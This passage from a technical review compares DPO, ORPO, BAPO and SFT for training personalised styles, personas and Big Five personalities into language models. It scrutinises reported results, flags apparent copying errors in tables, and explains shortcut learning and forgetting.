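### Fairness to ORPO

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO for base models, but in this experiment it started from a model that had already finished SFT and preference training. Results from Liu and colleagues on general benchmarks suggest this could matter. ORPO had the highest average score of the DPO-style methods they compared when training started from the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, but it had no such lead with the instruction-tuned versions, where different methods did best on different tests. The starting model may not be the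 whole explanation, because the instruction-tuned models also learned from different data, answers they had generated themselves.

Lee and colleagues also skipped the usual step of fine-tuning the model on each preference's chosen answers before DPO. They did not run plain SFT either, which is a more serious omission. ORPO's loss is largely imitation, and the chosen answers came from existing datasets, not from Phi-3. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that imitating other models' answers could halve a chat model's quality score. Lee and colleagues attribute ORPO's results to its lack of a reference model, which they say makes it better at acquiring new knowledge and worse at preserving the old. If SFT alone had lost 11 points on PIQA, imitation would be the better explanation.

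Lee and colleagues also report neither DPO's beta nor ORPO's lambda. They took the learning rate from the recipe for Zephyr, a DPO model. They tried several strengths of BAPO's extra term but describe no similar search for the baselines. If they used the common lambda of 0.1, that alone could have lowered ORPO's reward accuracy, because it barely reduces the probability of rejected answers. By contrast, *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026), which uses both methods to train personality traits, lists a lambda of 0.1 and gives DPO and ORPO the same QLoRA rank, learning rate and three epochs. Its SFT baseline is less well matched, with half the rank and adapters on only two of the seven types of weight matrix.

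Lee and colleagues define reward accuracy as how often the policy prefers the chosen answer, but they don't say whether they subtract the reference model's log-probabilities. Their table has a dash for the starting model, which suggests that they did for DPO, because subtraction would make all of the starting model's implicit rewards zero and so unable to rank answers. ORPO has no reference model, so its natural score is the policy's own average log-probability per token.

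If the two methods were scored in these different ways, ORPO faced a harder test. In the worked pair of blunt and cheerful explanations, for example, the policy with log-probabilities of −39 and −36 is correct relative to the reference model but wrong on its own probabilities. The same model could therefore score higher if it were labelled DPO. Scoring every model both ways would show how much of the 8.6-point gap is real, and would require no further training.

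### Suspect figures in the tables

Some of the knowledge scores that Lee and colleagues report for ORPO are hard to believe. Of the nine scores for each dataset, six are identical for styles and domains, and the other three differ by at most 0.4 points. Eight of the nine standard deviations also match, although one set covers six style models and the other covers four domain models. No other method shows this pattern. ORPO's reward accuracy and alignment scores differ between the datasets, so the most likely explanation is that one set of knowledge results appears twice. ORPO's 11-point loss on PIQA would then be evidence about styles or domains, but not both.

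The starting score on CommonsenseQA, another set of everyday questions, also looks wrong. Phi-3-mini supposedly scored 46.0% before training and 68.7% after DPO on styles, but training a model to be friendly or concise is unlikely to raise its score by 23 points. The other model in the paper, Gemma-2B, also starts at 46.0% on this test, so somebody may have copied its figure into the Phi-3 row. If so, ORPO's apparent gain, to 60.7%, is probably a loss, as on the other question sets.

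DPOP is a variant of DPO that penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability. A third oddity is that its helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty scores on the domain preferences are identical to IPO's, including the standard deviations, even though DPOP preserved the model's knowledge and IPO did not.

All three problems were in the first preprint by Lee and colleagues and remain in the revised preprint, which has the same title as the version they published in *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2024.

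The paper also claims more for ORPO than its table supports. It says ORPO consistently outperformed the other methods on MMLU when domain training improved the scores. ORPO had the highest scores in science and technology (51.1%) and social science (69.9%), but in the humanities it fell from 55.4% to 50.5%, and in the remaining subjects it ended slightly below the starting model. The unweighted average of the four is 59.2% for ORPO, 58.9% for DPO and 59.8% for BAPO, so ORPO has no general advantage.

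Even with these doubts, DPO probably fitted the preference pairs better under the settings Lee and colleagues chose, and it caused less forgetting on at least one of the two datasets. The size of either difference is uncertain, and a tuned ORPO could well have come closer to DPO.

### A comparison on users' own writing

Few other studies train both methods on the same personalised pairs. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does so in a preliminary experiment, in which a model had to write the Amazon review that a particular user would write. The main experiments use one shared Llama 2 7B model and put examples of the user's earlier writing in the prompt, so the evidence concerns personalisation in general more than separate models.

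They scored each generated review by its word overlap with the real one. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words, DPO scored 0.355 for film and television reviews and 0.371 for music, against 0.345 and 0.354 for ORPO. On ROUGE-L, which measures longer word sequences in the same order, the two methods differed by at most 0.002. DPO had a clearer lead on METEOR, at 0.275 in both categories against 0.245 and 0.241. METEOR gives more weight to covering the words of the real review than to leaving out unnecessary ones, so longer outputs may explain part of that lead. DPO's METEOR score is identical to four decimal places in the two categories, which may be another copying error.

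IPO again came last by a wide margin, with ROUGE-1 scores of 0.252 and 0.161. Two independent studies have found IPO much worse than DPO on personalised data, although neither reports tuning IPO. DPO and ORPO ranked in the same order as in Lee and colleagues' study, but the gap between them is small, and Jin and colleagues give no measure of chance variation.

Jin and colleagues also tested a separate adapter for each user. With SFT, separate adapters outperformed the shared model on all four main tasks, usually by a small amount. On scientific abstracts, for example, they raised ROUGE-1 from 0.367 to 0.375. Preference training reversed this result. The best method, which uses the DPO loss on specially selected pairs, scored 0.448 on abstracts with a shared model and 0.391 with separate adapters. The shared model also scored higher on product reviews and news headlines.

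They suspect that each user has too little data for preference training. Their datasets average between 34 and 71 prompts per user, whereas Lee and colleagues trained each style model on 45,000 pairs. A separate DPO model therefore seems better suited to a persona that many users share, or one a developer can generate data for, than to an individual with a short history.

### Forgetting and BAPO's anchor term

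DPO's side effects can depend on which preference the model is trained for, and the averages hide this. Lee and colleagues found that training for literature lowered the Science QA score much more than training for academic answers did. The concise style reduced knowledge of the humanities more than the friendly style did, but the friendly style reduced honesty more. Academic training slightly improved honesty.

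In one of their examples, the DPO model trained for literature has learned the style but stopped correcting a false premise. A user asks how much water to add to a melon to make a watermelon. The starting model explains that this is impossible because they are different fruits. The DPO model answers in a poetic tone and recommends a cup of water for every pound of melon.

To find the cause, Lee and colleagues tracked three answers to each prompt: the chosen one, the rejected one and the base response, written by the starting model. Under DPO, the chosen answer's probability rose quickly and then levelled off, without the likelihood displacement observed in other studies. But the base response became less likely along with the rejected one, and its probability fell more for styles than for domains. DPO's loss function has no term to counteract this decline.

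BAPO adds such a term. For a base response y_b, the anchor is

max( 0, log[π_ref(y_b | x) / π(y_b | x)] )

and the full loss is the DPO loss plus 5 times the anchor. Suppose the reference model gives the base response a log-probability of −30. If training lowers this to −34, the anchor is 4 and adds 20 to a DPO loss that started at 0.69. If the base response becomes more likely than before, the anchor is zero. Below the starting value, the anchor pushes the base response up with a strength of 5, while DPO pushes any one answer up or down with a strength of at most beta, which is usually 0.1 to 0.5. The term therefore acts almost as a floor under the base response.

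The anchor is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF, with the two models' roles reversed. RLHF penalises the policy for generating text that the reference model is unlikely to generate. If the base responses are random samples from the reference model, the average anchor is at least KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows as the policy becomes less likely to generate the reference model's text. The anchor therefore restrains BAPO's policy on text outside the preference pairs, which DPO's gradient does not do.

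The anchor also creates a conflict for personas that depart from the model's usual behaviour. Because probabilities sum to 1, a policy that kept every possible base response at least as likely as before would be identical to the reference model. For the blunt user, the base response is the cheerful explanation, which the model should stop writing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem with a user who wants humorous but potentially harmful answers from a harmless model. The few BAPO samples they print do change in tone, so the anchor allows some change in practice. Reward accuracy doesn't measure how much, because the chosen answer can score higher than the rejected one while the base response remains the most likely.

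On Phi-3-mini, BAPO appears to avoid any trade-off. It had the highest reward accuracy, at 97.8% for styles and 97.0% for domains, and kept PIQA at 78.0%. Lee and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why an anchor might help a model learn faster. They assume that the reward is linear in d features, of which only k concern personal taste and the rest general quality. If the general part is already known, the estimation error for the personal part grows with √k instead of √d. The result is plausible under those assumptions, but it relates only loosely to the method, because the anchor only discourages change and does not provide the general part.

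The advantage also nearly vanishes on the second model, Gemma-2B. DPO and BAPO both reached 95.4% reward accuracy on styles, and 98.2% and 98.3% respectively on domains. Average alignment on styles fell from 67.4% before training to 63.9% with DPO and 64.2% with BAPO, so the anchor prevented very little of the forgetting. On the same domain preferences, DPO reached only 87.1% with the larger Phi-3-mini, compared with 98.2% on Gemma-2B. The lower figure seems to reflect the particular training run more than a limit of the loss, and the same may be true of ORPO's 79.2%.

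A simpler precaution is to use a smaller adapter, since Lee and colleagues found more forgetting at higher LoRA ranks. A comparison of forgetting between two methods should therefore use the same rank for both.

### When the pairs teach the wrong difference

A preference pair records which answer is better, but not why. If the answers differ in several ways, training can reduce the loss through whichever difference is easiest to learn. For example, in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) set out to train a Socratic coach that would meet excuses and complaints with probing questions. Malíčková fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,458 conversations and then applied DPO for one epoch to 440 pairs, with a beta of 0.15. In each pair, the chosen answer was a short question and the rejected answer was a long, compliant reply.

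The test consisted of 18 scenarios in seven languages. After DPO, every reply was short, averaging 3.2 words, but only 12% to 32% of replies ended in a question, depending on the type of scenario. The unweighted average over the five types was 21.6%. Before DPO, the fine-tuned model averaged 95 words per reply and ended 21.4% of its replies with a question. The original Llama model ended fewer than 1.5% of its replies that way. On these figures, SFT taught the model to ask questions, and DPO shortened its replies without making it ask more often.

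The DPO loss explains this outcome. At a beta of 0.15, an implicit reward margin of 2 requires a change of 13.3 in the log-probability gap. A rejected reply of 95 words has roughly 130 tokens, so making each token about 10% less likely, a drop of 0.1 in log-probability, is nearly enough. If the change had to come from a chosen answer of five tokens, each token would need to become about 14 times as likely. Making long replies less likely takes a much smaller change per token, and it works for all 440 pairs whether or not the model learns anything about questions.

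The measure of questioning is also crude because it checks only whether a reply ends with a question mark. Before DPO, one long reply asked "Which Monday?" and what the user was doing today, but it could count as a failure because of the text after those questions. After DPO, the model replied "Who and what?" to a user who felt like a burden to everyone, which counts as a success. The true change in Socratic behaviour could therefore be worse than the percentages suggest. Malíčková warns that such short questions may seem hostile to people in distress and that the model is not a therapeutic tool.

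Malíčková interprets the lower question rate in crisis scenarios (12%, compared with 32% for excuses) as the model adapting to context. With about 25 test cases of each type, those rates amount to roughly three and eight replies, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate test with ten prompts per language, the model asked no questions in Slovak, the main language of its training, and six in Spanish. This result is also hard to reconcile with the model having learned the persona well.

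Malíčková did not train an ORPO version, but it might have produced more questions. ORPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the length of the rejected answers would have offered less of a shortcut, and its imitation term would have kept training the model on the chosen questions. A more reliable solution for either method is to change the pairs, for example by making some of the rejected answers short statements, so that length alone no longer distinguishes them from the chosen questions.

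Length may also have made the style preferences in the BAPO study easier to learn. Lee and colleagues note that answers in P-Soups vary in length between preferences, while those in DSP are fairly uniform. DPO's reward accuracy was 6.1 points higher on P-Soups than on DSP, but ORPO's was 5.4 points higher even though ORPO averages over length, so length is unlikely to be the only reason.

The pairs in Jin and colleagues' DPO baseline have a similar weakness. The chosen answer was the user's real text, and the rejected answer came from the base model. A policy can tell the two answers apart by learning how human writing differs from machine writing, without learning anything about the user. On three of four tasks, the DPO model scored well below the SFT model it started from. On abstracts, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.249, against 0.367 for SFT. GPT-5 rated the writing quality of five sample abstracts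 between 2 and 4 out of 10 for DPO and between 6 and 8 for SFT.

For book reviews, Jin and colleagues also tried using other users' real reviews as the rejected answers, so that both answers in each pair were written by humans. DPO's ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.332 to 0.360, a larger gain than the gap between DPO and ORPO in their preliminary comparison, although that comparison used other product categories. Their own method generates ten candidates from the fine-tuned model and selects a pair by similarity to the user's real text, favouring pairs that the model does not already rank confidently. With the same DPO loss, this method raised the score for writing abstracts from 0.249 to 0.448. Part of that improvement comes from using ROUGE both to select the training pairs and to grade the results.

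## Personality trained in and measured by questionnaire

A trained persona can also be judged by giving the model a standard personality test and checking whether its answers describe the intended character. Two studies that did this seem to disagree, though they differ in their training data, their tests and what they count as success. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models with SFT and DPO and obtained close to the highest and lowest possible scores on the traits they targeted. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput and colleagues trained models with SFT, DPO and ORPO, which matched their assigned personality about as often as guessing would.

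### The Big Five and their questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) defines the two ends of each trait roughly as follows.

| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative | Conventional, prefers routine |
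| Conscientiousness | Organised, disciplined | Careless, spontaneous |
| Extraversion | Outgoing, talkative | Reserved, prefers solitude |
| Agreeableness | Kind, cooperative | Critical, blunt |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, moody | Calm, resilient |

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) measures these traits with 44 statements. The IPIP-NEO, usually given in a 120-statement version, also measures narrower aspects of each trait. Both include statements worded in opposite directions. For extraversion, the items listed in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) include "Make friends easily" and "Don't talk a lot". A model that strongly agrees with both gets a 5 for the first and, after the usual reversal, a 1 for the second, for an average of 3. This prevents a model that agrees with everything from scoring high on the trait, but a score of 3 can come from either neutral or contradictory answers.

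Chat models have a typical profile before any persona training. Without a persona, Llama-3-70B scored 4.6 for agreeableness and 2.1 for neuroticism on the BFI. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In self-reports, the tuned versions scored higher for openness and agreeableness and lower for neuroticism. An anxious or disagreeable persona is therefore further from the starting point than a kind and calm one.

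### Training on contrasting dialogues

Li and colleagues wanted to base personality on how people write rather than on descriptions of traits. They used 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the writers' Big Five scores. For each trait, they treated the top third of scores as high and the bottom third as low, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B to complete posts at either level. They then used these small models to steer Llama-3-70B as it wrote 100,000 replies, one for each of the five traits at each level in 10,000 everyday social scenes. At each step, they added half the small model's score for each possible next token to the large model's score.

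In one scene, a man has helped a friend out of trouble and asks how the friend is feeling. The highly agreeable reply thanks him warmly, while the disagreeable one rejects his sympathy and denies owing him anything. For DPO, the chosen reply has the desired level of the trait and the rejected reply has the opposite level. Since both respond to the same remark, the trait is the main difference between them. The model can rely little on length, the shortcut that spoiled Malíčková's Socratic coach, because high and low replies differ by at most about six tokens on average for any trait.

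Two graduate students compared 200 BIG5-CHAT replies with ones that Llama-3-70B wrote when it only had the trait in its prompt. They judged that the BIG5-CHAT reply expressed the trait better in 50% of the pairs and the other reply did in 10%, with the rest tied. This comparison checked the training data, and the researchers did not ask people to rate the trained models.

Li and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for one epoch, with a beta of 0.1 for DPO. The prompt named the trait and its level during both training and testing, so the right control is the original model with the trait in its prompt. The table gives the average score across the five traits for high and low targets.

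| Model and test | No persona | Prompt only (high / low) | SFT (high / low) | DPO (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BFI | 3.0 | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| 8B, IPIP-NEO | 3.2 | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| 70B, BFI | 3.8 | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| 70B, IPIP-NEO | 3.5 | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

SFT and DPO did about equally well. With the 70B model, a one-line prompt came close to both, and any difference at the high end would be hard to see because 5.0 is the maximum. The gains from training were at the low end, at 0.2 or 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

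Longer prompts removed even that advantage. With a prompt listing adjectives for the trait, the 70B model scored 5.0 and 1.0 on the BFI, more extreme than with either training method. On the IPIP-NEO it scored 4.9 and 1.2, the same as with both. Li and colleagues discount this result because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaires, so the prompt partly supplies the answers. The objection is fair, but it applies to some extent to every version of the test, because a model that knows what "extraversion" means can work out that an extravert would agree with a statement about being talkative, whatever it has learned from the dialogues.

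They also criticise prompting for exaggerating traits, yet their trained models have equally extreme scores. The high-trait training data came from the top third of Facebook users, few of whom would strongly agree with every positive statement and strongly disagree with every negative one. A model that scores 5.0 has followed the instruction, but it is not necessarily closer to a realistic person than one that scores 4.2.

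Averages over five traits also hide a discrepancy in the 8B model's neuroticism scores after DPO. On the BFI, it scored 3.5 when the target was high neuroticism and 1.1 when the target was low, which indicates strong control over the trait. On the IPIP-NEO, which is meant to measure the same trait, the scores were 3.8 and 3.7, which indicates almost no control.

### Effects on reasoning

Li and colleagues then tested the models on reasoning, again with the trait in the prompt. The table shows percentages for the 70B model, with high-trait and low-trait versions separated by a slash. Each figure is an average over the five traits, except in the neuroticism row.

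| | No persona | Prompt only | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five areas combined | 54.5 | 49.7 / 50.1 | 60.1 / 59.1 | 48.3 / 53.4 |
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 50.8 / 46.9 | 63.6 / 62.2 | 52.7 / 60.5 |
| Mathematics, neuroticism only | 59.8 | 29.1 / 61.8 | 59.4 / 65.3 | 22.1 / 62.5 |
| Common sense | 53.7 | 58.0 / 60.0 | 79.4 / 78.0 | 53.0 / 62.8 |
| General knowledge | 54.0 | 45.4 / 49.6 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 39.5 / 47.1 |

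On these figures, SFT improved reasoning and DPO reduced it, but most of the SFT gain comes from CommonsenseQA. The original 70B model scored only 27.0% on that test, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, while the much smaller 8B model scored 51.8%. The 70B model probably had trouble with the answer format that SFT fixed. Without the common-sense area, SFT averages 55.3% for high traits and 54.4% for low ones, against 54.8% for the original model, so the improvement almost disappears. DPO still averages less, at 47.2% and 51.1%.

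Under DPO, the mathematics score fell to 22.1% only for high neuroticism; the other nine settings scored between 54.4% and 62.7%. Prompting alone lowered the score to 29.1%, so most of the drop came with the instruction to be neurotic, and DPO added about seven points to the drop. SFT avoided almost all of it. One of the two mathematics tests, GSM8K, requires an exact final answer, so a worried reply that never reaches a number counts as wrong. This may explain part of the drop, but the published scores do not separate such replies from faulty calculations.

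DPO's other losses were mainly on multiple-choice tests. The highly agreeable DPO model solved 87.3% of GSM8K problems, up from the original model's 80.6%, but its MMLU score fell from 74.5% to 34.3%. Software for multiple-choice tests usually compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options and doesn't ask it to write anything. DPO may have distorted those probabilities while leaving the model able to reason in full sentences. If so, the low average overstates the loss of ability, but the distortion would still matter to developers whose applications rely on those probabilities.

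Li and colleagues see a resemblance to human psychology, in which neuroticism tends to go with poorer performance on reasoning tasks. The 8B results do not support this. After DPO, the 8B model solved 71.9% of GSM8K problems with high neuroticism and 3.0% with low neuroticism, the reverse of the pattern in the 70B model. The ranking of the methods also changed. Averaged over all its tests, the 8B model scored 43.9% without a persona, 35.7% and 32.3% after SFT, and 38.3% and 31.6% after DPO. Such unstable effects probably reflect particular training runs more than a general link between personality and reasoning.

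### Style in new scenes

DPO had a clearer advantage over SFT when the models replied in scenes absent from the training data. A trained classifier recognised the intended trait level in these replies significantly more often after DPO than after SFT, which did about as well as prompting. The questionnaires had shown no such difference between DPO and SFT.

This fits how the losses work. SFT imitates the whole chosen reply, much of which any polite person might say, while DPO amplifies whatever distinguishes that reply from the opposite one. However, the classifier learned from the same Facebook posts as the models that generated the training data. It therefore gives high scores to the verbal habits that DPO amplifies, and people might not find the DPO replies more convincing.

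*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) provides some independent support. The method trains a small network, partly on BIG5-CHAT data, to convert five target trait scores into a learned prefix for a frozen model. It then uses DPO to make the dialogue more natural without losing the traits. In the tests, two copies of the model with different profiles talked for ten turns, and three language models judged which copy showed more of a given trait. The judges were right 75.3% of the time with DPO and 69.7% when SFT on the preferred replies replaced it. Each figure comes from 100 dialogues, so the gap could be due to chance.

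The way pairs are scored also affects what DPO improves. Cho and colleagues ranked candidate replies by naturalness minus a penalty for missing the target profile. When they applied DPO to a model that received its profile as numbers in the prompt, naturalness rose from 46.2 to 48.8 out of 100, but trait accuracy fell from 69.0% to 60.0%.

### Five traits at once

Rajput and colleagues started with 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays by students. OpenAI's moderation rules excluded about 300 of them from the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, so the researchers used the remaining 2,100 or so for every model. The essays average about 770 words, and each is labelled high or low on all five traits, based on the student's own questionnaire, which gives 32 possible profiles. Each training prompt contains a full profile and an instruction to write an essay as a person with that profile. For DPO and ORPO,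 the chosen answer is an essay by a student with that profile, and the rejected answer is a randomly selected essay by a student whose profile differs in at least one trait. Each chosen essay appears in three such pairs.

At test time, the model answers IPIP-NEO statements as a person with a stated profile. An average above 3 on a trait counts as high. The model matches a profile only if all five traits agree with it. The table shows how many of the 32 profiles each model matched.

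| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 128 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Total with questionnaire data in training | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Guessing would match 4 of the 128 on average, and random variation would often produce totals from 2 to 6. Models that ignored the prompt and always described the same character would also total exactly 4, because each model's fixed profile would match one of the 32. These results therefore do not show that any method worked, or that DPO, ORPO and SFT differ. Rajput and colleagues trained each version only once, but repeated runs would be unlikely to raise such totals enough to show success.

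They also tried versions of three of the models with safety training removed, in case that training was preventing unpleasant profiles. None of these versions matched more than 3 of the 32 profiles. GPT-3.5, which they trained only with SFT, matched 1, or 2 with questionnaire data.

### Accuracy per trait and per profile

Rajput and colleagues say that their accuracy on individual traits was close to the 60–80% reported in earlier work. Guessing would give 50%. Matching a whole profile is harder because all five traits must be correct at once. If a model gets each trait right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it matches the profile in 0.7^5 ≈ 17% of cases. At 60% per trait the figure is 8%, and at 80% it is 33%.

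Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Suppose a model adjusts its extraversion to the prompt but always describes itself as open, conscientious, agreeable and calm. Over the 32 profiles, it is always right on extraversion and right half the time on each of the other four traits, so it averages 60% but matches only 2 complete profiles. Reporting the average, or only extraversion, would make this model look much better than it is.

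But multiplication does not fully explain the table. An accuracy of 60% per trait would give about 10 matches out of 128 if errors were independent, or 8 if answers were fixed on four traits. DPO had 3 and ORPO had 5, so the open models were probably close to guessing on most individual traits as well.

Whole-profile matching is the right test for a developer who wants a specific character, since a shy, careful person and an outgoing, careful one behave differently. But it is harsh, because a model that misses one trait scores the same as one that misses all five, and an average of 2.9 instead of 3.1 can turn a match into a failure. In one example, SFT-trained GPT-3.5 labelled a student extraverted because of an essay about a fun night out, although the student's label was introverted. It got the other four traits right, so it scored 80% by trait and zero by profile.

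Cho and colleagues use a measure that gives credit for near misses. They set a target from 0 to 100 for each trait, score the model on questionnaires not used in training, and calculate the root-mean-square error over the profile. Scoring 50 on every trait would give an error of about 29. Across three models, writing the target scores into the prompt gave errors of 18 to 25, and FATE-5 gave errors of 9 to 12. Whole profiles can therefore be controlled, at least in self-description. Unlike the other two studies, FATE-5 trained the model directly on questionnaire answers calculated from each target profile.

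### Why the two studies differ

Both studies named the desired traits in the prompt, so this does not explain the gap in their results. Before any training, prompting alone put Llama-3-8B on the correct side of 3 for every trait and level in the BIG5-CHAT tests, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B matched only 2 of 32 profiles in the essay study. The essay test was evidently much harder even without training, so DPO and ORPO cannot be responsible for that difference.

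One reason is the number of traits targeted at once. Li and colleagues set one trait at a time, ignored what happened to the other four, and left interactions between traits to future work. Hoppe and colleagues aimed for three traits at once, and their DPO baseline barely moved from the starting model's scores.

The answer scale may also have pushed the results towards chance. In the format that Rajput and colleagues used for their profile results, 1 means "Very much like me" and 5 means the opposite, whereas questionnaires more often use 5 for strong agreement. A model that sometimes followed the usual convention would have some of its answers scored backwards. Rajput and colleagues tested two other formats for stability but published profile matches only for this one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

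The preference pairs also differ in quality. Two replies to the same remark differ mainly in the trait, while two random essays differ in topic, mood, writing skill and the events of the day, as well as in two or three traits on average. Most of the differences unrelated to traits should cancel out over many pairs, because an essay chosen for one profile can be rejected for another. The remaining signal is weak and difficult to learn from fewer than 6,000 pairs. Rajput and colleagues chose random essays rather than exact opposites so that the models would also learn subtle distinctions between profiles. This is reasonable in principle, but it probably requires clearer data.

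The essays may contain too little information about personality. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the same essay collection, and it identified each trait with only 50–60% accuracy. If a classifier trained to detect the traits can barely do so, a language model has little to learn from the essays. Rajput and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend data in which people respond to specific situations.

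Adding questionnaire items did not help, but it matters that the models were not trained to produce the answers. The training prompt included a person's answers to about half of the questionnaire, while the target text was still the essay. In FATE-5, the training target was the answer itself.

Rajput and colleagues report that fine-tuning made questionnaire answers more stable, reducing their spread by 15–33%. They attribute this to preference training as well as SFT, but the published table covers only SFT. It is also unclear whether a smaller spread is an improvement. The calculation covers all 32 profiles, and a model that follows its instructions should give very different answers for a shy profile and an outgoing one. If the figures pool those answers, a smaller spread could mean that the profile has less effect on the model's answers.

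### What self-report shows about behaviour

No human raters judged the trained models' essays, so the profile results show only how the models describe themselves. Several studies have tested whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the same direction as in human research, compared with 50% expected by chance. A prompt asking for an agreeable persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness but had no measurable effect on sycophancy.

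Part of the problem is the breadth of the traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. They compared the BFI with questions about specific behaviours, such as whether the model intended to be careful in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour on three tasks at about 0.40 on average over 11 models, while the Big Five correlations were at most 0.07. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for the specific questions disappeared for sycophancy, which suggests that the model had been influenced by its own earlier answers.

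These correlations come from small variations in one model's answers under different random seeds, temperatures and system prompts, so they are not direct evidence of how a model trained to be disagreeable would act. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried persona prompts, which made self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared different models instead. It turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and found that self-reports poorly predicted how 25 models ranked in practice.

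None of this work examined models trained with DPO or ORPO to have a particular personality. Such training could connect words and behaviour more firmly than a prompt does, and FATE-5 provides some evidence that it does. When Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaire answers from training, judges could no longer tell which speaker had more of a trait, and their accuracy fell from 75.3% to 51.3%. Learning to answer the questionnaire had evidently made the personality more visible in conversation.

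In the same experiments, PsychAdapter, another trained method, produced a personality that showed in dialogue but not in its questionnaire scores. Its questionnaire error on Llama-3-8B was 28.8, no better than answering 50 for everything. Judges reading its dialogues identified the speaker with more of the trait 77.0% of the time, slightly more often than for FATE-5. Human raters did so 71.2% of the time for PsychAdapter and 78.7% for FATE-5.

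## Personas written into the prompt

When one model serves many people, the persona in its prompt can be a one-sentence description, a list of biographical facts or a record of earlier choices. The DPO loss keeps its form, with this information, u, added to the prompt:

−log σ( beta × log[π(y_w | x, u) / π_ref(y_w | x, u)] − beta × log[π(y_l | x, u) / π_ref(y_l | x, u)] )

The reference model is also given the persona u, so the implicit reward measures only what training adds beyond the persona's effect on the reference model. If "this user wants short answers" already makes the reference model write less, that effect cancels out of the reward margin. An improvement over a model without the persona in its prompt can therefore come from the preference training, the persona text, or both.

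### Inferring personas from existing pairs

Ordinary preference datasets record which answer people chose but nothing about the people themselves. To add personas, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, gave a language model a prompt with both answers and asked for a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer the chosen one. They then swapped the answers to get a persona for someone who would prefer the rejected one. One prompt asks about taking brownies to a cake sale. A user who values simplicity would like the direct answer that most people chose, while a practical user might prefer the rejected one because it also covers packaging.

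GPT-4o checked the personas by reading each one and picking the answer that such a user would prefer. It picked the intended answer for 91% of the personas that Llama 3.1 405B wrote, and three doctoral students agreed with its choices in 90% of a sample. Human raters found the personas behind rejected answers plausible, but thought they applied to somewhat fewer people. In BeaverTails, a dataset of advice questions, personas behind chosen answers were typically described with words like "meticulous" and "diverse", and those behind rejected answers with words like "to-the-point" and "concise". Ordinary preference training on these data would push a model away from what users who like concise answers want.

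Balepur and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, using SFT followed by DPO at a beta of 0.1. They used 2,449 pairs from BeaverTails, 1,059 from the Helpful and Harmless data and 328 from Mnemonic, a dataset of memory aids for vocabulary. Each training prompt included the persona behind the chosen answer. They also trained a plain DPO model on the same datasets without personas.

### Plain DPO given the same persona

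In the main test, both models received the same persona in the prompt. Prometheus, an open judge model with 7 billion parameters, compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. A model won only if Prometheus picked its answer both times. On personalisation, the persona-trained model won 45.8% of comparisons, tied 27.4% and lost 26.7%. On general quality, it won 39.3%, tied 29.1% and lost 31.5%.

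The combined score is the average of 100 × (2s − 1) over the two criteria, where s is the share of untied comparisons that the persona-trained model won. Zero means no difference, and 100 means the persona-trained model won every untied comparison. The table reports personas behind chosen answers separately from those behind rejected ones. The test personas came either from the test pair itself or from the most similar training prompt. The second source was included because a persona inferred from the test pair can reveal what the preferred answer contains.

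| Dataset and source of persona | Personas behind chosen answers | Personas behind rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, similar prompt | 21.3 | 17.9 |
| BeaverTails, test pair | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| Helpful and Harmless, similar prompt | 3.3 | 35.6 |
| Helpful and Harmless, test pair | 9.4 | 28.6 |
| Mnemonic, similar prompt | 20.7 | 13.3 |
| Average | 13.4 | 23.3 |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that plain DPO can sometimes adapt to the personas behind chosen answers but rarely to those behind rejected ones. The 60/40 example gives a reason to expect this. If the detailed answer is chosen in 75% of pairs, the target of training without personas at a beta of 0.1 is to raise that answer's log-odds by 11 for every user. At test time, a user who asks for a detailed answer gets what training already favours, but for a user who wants a concise one, a single sentence in the prompt has to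 outweigh the whole shift.

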